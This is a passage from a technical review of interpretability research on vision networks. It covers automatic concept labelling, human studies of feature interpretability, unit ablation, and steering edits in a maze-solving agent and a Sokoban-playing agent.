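Feature maps also allow researchers to name channels automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a set of images in which people had marked the regions showing 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures. Labels for scenes and textures cover whole images, and a program added colour labels for every pixel. The method then treats each channel as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

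1. Run the network on every image and record the channel's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's responses exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by interpolation, and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the area that either of them covers, adding up both areas over all relevant images. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
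5. Give the channel the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.
6. Count how many different concepts the layer's channels match.

If a channel marks 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 30,000 pixels as "lamp", and 4,000 are in both, the IoU is 4,000/36,000, or 0.11. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. But two random regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025, so a match is unlikely to be due to chance. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks.

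They checked the labels with human raters, using AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The raters saw the 15 image regions that excited a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In this table, the last two columns cover only the units that people had been able to describe:

| Convolutional layer | Units people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
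|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People could describe about three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden's colour and texture labels often did not match what people saw. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can detect something understandable and still score badly because Broden has no label for it.

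### What changes the number of matches

Colours and textures dominated AlexNet's early layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the later ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to more networks. ResNet had the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet (another very deep design), VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Some channels in ResNet and DenseNet matched buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25. Such close matches would be hard to explain if cells in deep maps were usually far from the regions they responded to.

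The ranking partly reflects the number of channels. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided by that number, VGG came first. In another experiment, they removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, added global average pooling and tripled the width of the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. The layer then matched many more concepts, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts.

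The training task had a large effect even when the design stayed the same. AlexNet matched more concepts when trained to recognise scenes than when trained to recognise objects, perhaps because scenes contain many kinds of object. Versions trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A version trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's responses during training, raised accuracy slightly but significantly reduced the number of concepts matched.

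These networks all keep spatial structure through convolution, so spatial structure cannot explain the differences between them. It might still make a high count possible.

### Mixing the channels

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are special. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation Q, which mixes the responses at each position without losing any information. If f is the list of 256 responses at one position and g is the rest of the network, then

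```
r = Q f        and        g(f) = g(Qᵀ r)
```

Here Qᵀ undoes the rotation. A network that receives r and begins by applying Qᵀ therefore gives exactly the same answers as before. With only two channels, one for ears and one for wheels, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

| Image contains | Ear channel | Wheel channel | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ear | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
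| a wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first mixture responds equally to ears and wheels, so it is polysemantic, although the two mixtures together still distinguish them.

After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer concepts. Partial rotations had smaller effects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's pooled output and retrained the three fully connected layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, so the later layers could use the rotated output almost as well as the original.

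The rotation applies the same mixture of channels at every position, so each new channel still has a feature map, the same receptive field and the same response to shifts of the image. Most of the matches between channels and concepts disappear even though this spatial structure is intact. Spatial structure is therefore not enough to make channels nameable, and training must also align concepts with single channels.

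ReLU may be part of the reason, because it acts on each channel separately and so treats single channels differently from mixtures of channels. If so, the cause is not specific to convolution, since fully connected layers also use ReLU.

*Feature Visualization* found that random combinations of channels often look interpretable, which seems to contradict the 80% drop. An example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggests that both can be true because a few top images can make a feature look more interpretable than it is. The images that most strongly activated one combination consistently showed heads, but the combination's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

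### Units without a map

Network Dissection can't fairly compare convolutional units with fully connected ones. A fully connected unit gives one number per photograph, so it can only mark the whole image or none of it. Suppose one such unit responds to every photograph that contains a lamp and to no others. If lamps fill 2% of those photographs, its IoU is 0.02, and the method records no match, even though the unit detects lamps perfectly. A low count of matches for a fully connected layer would therefore show only that its units have no maps, which is already known from the design.

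Other labelling methods avoid this problem by comparing whole images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to score how well a text fits an image. CLIP first scores every image in a collection against every word in a list. The network under study then processes the same images, and the method records one number per image for each unit, averaging over positions if the unit is a convolutional channel. The method then labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's responses, putting most of the weight on the images that activate the unit most.

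Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels on output units, whose correct names are known because each unit represents a class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name out of 1,000 for 95.0% of the output units. In a smaller network trained on scenes, it was right for 58.1% of the output units whose names are in Broden, while Network Dissection was right for 43.8%. Network Dissection partly works here because Broden's scene labels cover whole images.

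Output units belong to a fully connected layer, so these results show that a unit can have a nameable meaning without having a spatial activation map. But each output unit is trained to represent a class that people have already named. The relevant comparison is with the hidden units of a fully connected layer, which a ResNet doesn't have.

Oikarinen and Weng note that CLIP-Dissect has more difficulty detecting simple local patterns because it ignores positions, and that it works well only for concepts CLIP has learned. It could therefore underrate early convolutional channels by averaging away useful information in their maps.

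Colin and colleagues raise a broader objection to Network Dissection, that a unit that matches a concept is not necessarily understandable to people. The objection also applies to CLIP-Dissect, since both methods measure agreement with a list of words.

### Sanity checks for labels

A label can fit a unit's favourite images and still be wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring labels. Their introductory example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

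| Label | Recall: share of the unit's images that fit the label | Precision: share of the label's images that excite the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit responds to pets. Recall scores the label "animal", which is too general, as highly as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog", which is too specific. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above both.

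Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check measures of how well a concept describes a unit. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds random false labels until there are twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a measure that counts all correct answers depends almost entirely on the 999 images without it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing is only a minimum requirement.

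Network Dissection therefore uses a sound measure for its counts but not for its human check. Raters judged whether a label fit the images that activated a unit most strongly. This amounts to measuring recall, which never detected the added labels. A rater could accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, so some of the 71% of labels that raters accepted in AlexNet's last convolutional layer may be too general.

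Correlation did best at picking out the right labels for units whose function was known, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. It needs only one number per image, so it works equally well for convolutional and fully connected units. Researchers could use it to compare the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with the fully connected layer that follows, using the same images and list of words for both. A difference in scores would then no longer arise simply because only one layer has maps. However, the layers would still differ in depth, and averaging each feature map would discard useful information about where a channel responded.

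## Tests of whether people understand the features

Automatic labels don't show whether a person looking at the same images would understand what a unit responds to. Since 2020, researchers have tested this with experiments like those psychologists use to study perception.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. In the main version, a participant saw nine images that excite a channel strongly and nine that have the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs also excites it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthetic images from activation maximisation in others.

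The ten people in the first experiment were right in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic pictures, but close to chance with no reference images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, but people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. In a second experiment, 23 people also performed better with photographs, and experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw just one strongly activating image, they were right in 73% of trials with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic picture. The gap may depend on how researchers make the synthetic pictures, since participants in a 58-person study for *VITAL* (2025) found newer ones easier to describe.

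These scores are close to an upper limit, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the channel's range. The task also doesn't use spatial layout. Researchers rank the images by averaging the channel's feature map over all positions, and participants never see the map. Averaging reduces the channel to one number per image, like a fully connected unit. The high scores show that people can learn what many channels respond to, but they don't show that the grid of positions helped.

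### Nine networks compared

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task to nine networks and recruited more than 1,900 participants online. Seven networks were convolutional: InceptionV1, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt, a wide ResNet-50 and three ordinary ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The other two were vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They left out the first convolutional layers because people can read those filters directly.

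With photographs as references, the networks all scored around 80%, and few of the differences were significant. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't raise the scores. ConvNeXt and the transformers, the newest designs, scored lower than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional and the transformers are not, the type of layer doesn't explain the lower scores.

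Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. For two of the ResNet-50s, they chose the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. People shown synthetic references then did little better than guessing. Many participants had evidently learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, which is a much narrower skill than predicting its response to an ordinary photograph.

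Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether a unit is easier to understand if its response is concentrated in one place on its feature map. They compared the local contrast of the maps in the convolutional networks with the human scores and found no reliable relationship, with rank correlations from −0.24 to 0.14.

Geirhos and colleagues found a better predictor of the same human scores. They started with a photograph that strongly excites a unit and changed it in small steps to raise the response further. At each step, they measured how much the direction of steepest increase turned. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, this direction never turns. Units whose direction turned less were easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship is modest, but it suggests that the simplicity of a unit's computation may matter more than how concentrated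 its feature map is.

### Single units and dictionary features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the prediction task to compare single units with dictionary features in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They recruited 481 participants and tested 80 units per network. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's responses to them, which gave ten directions. They chose the direction that was most often strongest across those photographs. One group of participants judged the units and another judged the matching directions.

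They also noticed a shortcut in the task. If all the weakly exciting images show monkeys, a participant can rule out the new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit detects. So in their second and third experiments, they chose weakly exciting images from the same categories as the strongly exciting ones, or from closely related categories.

| Experiment | Single units | Dictionary features |
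|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary features scored 4 to 9 points higher, and their advantage grew with depth. Both groups saw features from the same layers of the same networks, so convolution can't explain the difference. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues gave similar evidence, since mixing the channels removed most matches with labelled concepts without changing the spatial structure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found in a user study that AlexNet's units were less interpretable than the principal components of their activity, which are directions that capture as much of the variation as possible.

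Single units in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored about the same, but ResNet-50's dictionary features were significantly easier to understand than VGG-16's. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* attributes this to ResNet-50 spreading its features over more units. Comparing single units in convolutional and fully connected networks could therefore be misleading. If a fully connected layer spread its features over more units, its single units would look harder to understand even if its features were not.

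### Passing the test with uninformative examples

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin and colleagues tested how much of the older task people could solve without understanding the feature. They kept the weakly exciting images but replaced the strongly exciting ones with images ranked in the middle, 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. The 62 people shown units from ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 shown units from the transformer ViT-B/32 scored 53.6%. Both results were significantly above chance, presumably because people could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly exciting images.

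Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from these new baselines, the order reverses:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative examples | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the room for improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues use the difference in points, which puts the transformer ahead. The last row shows that difference divided by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which makes the two networks nearly equal. The control therefore removes the evidence that people understood the convolutional network better, but it doesn't firmly establish that they understood the transformer better.

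Automated measures don't settle the comparison either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computed interpretability scores from example images, after checking its measures against human judgements. Transformers usually scored lower, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They applied these tasks to six vision transformers. Two were classifiers trained with labels, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

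The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's final representation. To compare features with similar roles, Colin and colleagues took one image from each of 559 categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction for that image. After quality checks, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic picture for the feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heatmaps showing where it responds in those photographs. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the feature's response changes.

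In the first task, people clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on the heatmap value at that point. If p is the share of pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and m is the share with values below the map's average, then

```
score = 0.5 · p/m                        if p < m
score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)      otherwise
```

Suppose 70% of pixels have below-average values. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one with a higher value than only 35% scores 0.25.

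In the second task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues measured the plausibility of each description by using CLIP to compare it with patches of the nine photographs, cut out around the peak of each heatmap. They measured agreement by comparing different people's descriptions of the same feature with each other, using a language model that scores how similar two sentences are. These are the median scores for each model:

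| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2, images alone | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3, images alone | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP, images and text | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP, images and text | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The plausibility scores look close together because their range is narrow. Even descriptions paired with images for a different feature score 0.19 on average. ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure. ImageNet accuracy did not predict any of the three scores. Confidence was also a poor predictor, since people were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

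### The link with locality

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that might explain these differences. The strongest predictor was locality of activation, which is how strongly a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. They suggest that a diffuse response is harder to interpret because the viewer has to guess what the highlighted regions have in common, instead of examining a specific object part or texture.

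They measured locality by applying a formula known as the Hoyer measure to the RISE heatmaps. For a map with n pixels whose values are x₁ to xₙ,

```
H = ( √n − Σ|x_i| / √(Σ x_i²) ) / ( √n − 1 )
```

Here are four maps of 16 pixels:

```
one pixel      block of four    four corners    all equal
1 0 0 0        1 1 0 0          1 0 0 1         1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0        1 1 0 0          0 0 0 0         1 1 1 1
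0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0         1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0          1 0 0 1         1 1 1 1
H = 1          H = 0.67         H = 0.67        H = 0
```

For the block of four, the values sum to 4 and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2, so H = (4 − 4/2)/(4 − 1) = 0.67.

Averaged over each model's features, H correlated at 0.91 with pointing accuracy (p = 0.011), 0.99 with plausibility (p < 0.001) and 0.82 with agreement (p = 0.048). The paper calls these rank correlations, but with six models and no ties, the only possible rank correlations above 0.8 are 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1. So 0.91 and 0.99 are probably ordinary correlations between the scores themselves.

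This is the most direct human evidence for a connection between space and interpretability, but the Hoyer measure does not depend on where the active pixels are. The block and the four corners get the same score, and shuffling a heatmap's pixels would leave H unchanged. The same is true of the inverse participation ratio that Ingrosso and Goldt used for filters. Colin and colleagues recognise this and also tried measuring grouping by how well a heatmap compresses as an image file, since clustered pixels compress better than scattered ones. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score higher on all three measures, but the correlation was significant only for agreement (−0.88), not for pointing (−0.64) or plausibility (−0.52). The evidence is stronger for responses that involve few pixels than for responses whose pixels lie together.

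### How far the correlation can be trusted

The pointing score and the locality measure both depend on RISE heatmaps. A noisy heatmap would look diffuse and be a poor standard for judging clicks, so both numbers would fall even if the feature fired in one small place.

The scoring formula alone does not create the link. When a response is concentrated, most pixels are below the map's average, so random clicks score lower. They would score 0.30 on average if 90% of pixels were below the map's average, compared with 0.50 if half were.

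Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.71, which is not significant with six models. The agreement score depends much less on the choice of heatmap method because it is calculated only from the descriptions, although the people who wrote them had seen the heatmaps. Its correlation with locality was the weakest of the three.

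Six models are very few for finding causes. Colin and colleagues compared eleven properties with three measures of interpretability, and among 33 correlations, one or two would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The link with plausibility is too strong to dismiss as chance, but another property could still explain it. One candidate is how well a model matches people's judgements of which objects are broadly similar. On one dataset of these judgements, this match correlated with all three measures at about 0.85.

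An experiment that changed a model gives that alternative some support. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgements. People found the adjusted version significantly more interpretable than either of the others. The nearest equivalent test for locality compares DINOv2 with DINOv3. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its pointing score was almost 9 points higher, but the two models also differ in other ways, including the size of the patches they cut an image into.

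### From local responses to local connections

The correlation would support the claim about convolution only if it also applied to networks that Colin and colleagues did not test. All six models were transformers, which let any patch influence any other instead of using small filters to limit each unit to its neighbourhood. Some still learned much more concentrated features than others. Local activation therefore depends on training and does not require local connections.

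Local connections don't guarantee concentrated responses either. A unit in ResNet-50's last feature map can receive input from the whole image, and a channel that detects grass or sky may respond across most of its map. Neyshabur, Pellegrini and Biroli found that fully connected networks trained on photographs can learn filters confined to a small region. All six transformers also keep their patches in a grid, so each feature has a map of where it responds, but their pointing scores ranged from 71% to 86%.

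Zimmermann and colleagues ran the only comparable test within convolutional networks and found no relationship between how concentrated feature maps were and human scores. This doesn't strictly contradict the result from Colin and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues compared single units, many of which may be polysemantic, and didn't show participants where a unit fired. Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models, used features from sparse autoencoders and showed people the heatmaps. Locality may matter mainly when people can see where a feature fires, or it may help predict which models people understand better but not which features within a model. Neither study tests these explanations.

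### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people understand the hidden units of a fully connected image network. The evidence that such units can be interpretable comes from researchers who inspected the pictures themselves, including Erhan and colleagues, Burger and colleagues, and Pearce and colleagues. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to judge AlexNet's units, but only those in its five convolutional layers.

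The transformers in the nine-network study don't fill this gap, although their units came from feedforward layers. Such a layer applies the same weights to each patch separately, so it works like a layer of 1 by 1 filters and keeps the grid, unlike a fully connected layer in the sense used here.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed an automated substitute for the prediction task, and its scores correlate well with human scores. An accompanying page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, applies it to 835 models and compares layer types, including convolutional and linear. But the linear units it takes from vision transformers come from attention heads, whose layers also process each patch separately.

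The existing methods would work on a fully connected network with little change. The prediction task needs only one number per image. RISE needs only the image and the unit's response, so it can produce a heatmap even for a unit that has no feature map. People could then try to predict which parts of an image activate that unit. A fair experiment would train both kinds of network on the same images to similar accuracy, extract dictionary features from both, and use uninformative examples to measure a separate baseline for each.

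## Whether readable features explain what the network does

A unit that responds to something people can name may still have little effect on a network's answers, so researchers also delete or edit units and measure what changes.

### Removing the most selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter most to a network's accuracy. They measured a unit's class selectivity with

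```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. For a convolutional channel, they first averaged the feature map over all positions. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1. They then fixed one unit, or one whole channel, at zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

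In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a selective channel tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. Class selectivity was therefore a poor guide to importance in both fully connected and convolutional networks.

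Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, and they warn that activation maximisation may mislead researchers who use it to study single units. But class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability. An edge detector responds to images from nearly every class, so it scores low even if it is easy to name. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as edges or textures.

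### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that average accuracy is a poor measure of what a channel does. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and removed a channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points.

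For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, almost any change to the network will appear to hurt the worst-affected class badly, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's channels into random mixtures, much as the Network Dissection experiment had done, and removed one mixture at a time. Accuracy on the worst-affected class fell less than when they removed single channels.

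Selectivity did predict this kind of damage, and so did a channel's match with labelled concepts, though less strongly. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a channel's removal, using only the channel's matches with concepts. It was right for 38.7% of the channels in two networks it had not seen, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A readable label therefore helps predict a channel's effect on the output, although the classifier was wrong more often than right.

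The training method could weaken the link between readable features and what the network does, even with the same spatial structure. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the last layer's channels during training, and found that far fewer of them matched a concept. Removing any one channel also did much less harm to the class it affected most, because the network had spread the information over many channels.

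Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed channels in groups. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how much each contributed to recognising ski resorts in the training images, then tested the network on new ones:

| Channels left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
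|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| all except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

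Bau and colleagues chose these channels for their importance, so the table doesn't show that readable channels matter more. Their evidence that they do comes from a separate comparison, in which channels important to many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than channels important to one class or none. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. A tree detector is useful for recognising parks, forests and ski resorts, so it can be readable and important despite low class selectivity.

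The same team edited a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. Setting 20 tree channels to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door channels at a chosen position could add a door there. This worked in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The feature maps let Bau and colleagues choose where to put the door.

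### What removing a unit can miss

Removing one unit can have no effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose a network answers "bedroom" whenever the responses of two bed detectors add up to more than 0.5, and both respond with 1 to a photograph of a bed. Removing one detector leaves the sum at 1, so the answer stays the same, but removing both lowers the sum to 0 and the network no longer answers "bedroom". *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that this kind of redundancy may explain why removal studies disagree. It adds that removal can show only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it needed to learn them.

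*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes penalising class selectivity during training as a way round this second problem. Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions of their input images. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some not at all, so a single claim about how much units matter is unlikely to hold for all of them.

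*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) measured how well units that respond to faces, bodies or scenes predict human brain activity. The study looked for such units in 35 trained networks, both convolutional networks and transformers, and used each network's activity to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Removing the selective units barely affected the predictions, and using those units alone made them substantially worse. Hu and colleagues cite this study, along with Morcos and colleagues, as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance for a task, but the study did not measure how much the networks themselves rely on the selective units.

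In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed category-selective units from their networks and found separate recognition deficits for different categories. However, Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard sets of test images picked out very different units as selective for the same category, so whether a unit counts as a "face unit" can depend on the images used to find it.

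### Moving the goal of a maze agent

Networks that choose actions give researchers more behaviour to predict than classifiers, which only name what is in a picture. Some of these networks act in a world that is itself a grid.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained to steer an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

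A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 positions. Mini and colleagues looked at the feature maps and found 11 channels whose strongest responses followed the cheese around the maze. To check this interpretation, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

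They then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting one position in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. To measure success, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the route to a target square. This averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. But if every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-move route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

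Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find. The 11 channels also seem to carry other information, because replacing their activity still changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place, compared with 1.26% when it was in a random place. Both figures are averages over every square in 30 mazes.

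Some edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues measured the difference in the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to.

### Changing a plan square by square

The match between network and world is even closer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards. It is a recurrent convolutional network, meaning it keeps an internal state and updates it repeatedly, here three times per move. Each of its three layers has a state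 of 8 by 8 positions and 32 channels, so every square of the board has its own 32 numbers in each layer.

Bush and colleagues suspected that these numbers encode a plan. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones trained directly on the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Adding the activity at neighbouring positions to a probe's input hardly improved its predictions, which means that the plan for a square was stored at that square.

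To find out whether the agent follows this plan, they tried to change it. One set of levels offers a short and a long route to the boxes, and the agent normally takes the short one. The intervention works as follows:

1. Train the probe on 3,000 games. It learns one list of 32 weights for each of its five answers: up, down, left, right and never.
2. Start a level with two routes.
3. At positions on the short route, add the weights for "never" to the network's own 32 numbers.
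4. At the first square of the long route, add the weights for the direction from which the agent would enter it.
5. Let the network choose a move, and repeat. Step 3 continues throughout the game, but step 4 stops once the agent has entered the square.
6. Count a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route.

If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w is the probe's list of weights for one answer, the probe's score for that answer is w·g. Replacing g with g + w always raises this score, because it adds w·w, which is positive. But only the agent's behaviour can show whether the rest of the network uses the numbers in the same way.

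In a second set of levels, they used the other probe to make the agent push a box along a longer route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they added random lists of weights of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same edit, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same edit, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
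| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights redirected the agent surprisingly often, and their success rates varied so much that, in every layer, at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The box result in the third layer is more convincing, because random weights almost never produced it. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probe decoded also changed to the new route, which suggests that the edit altered the agent's plan and not just its next move.

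### Reading the planning steps from the weights

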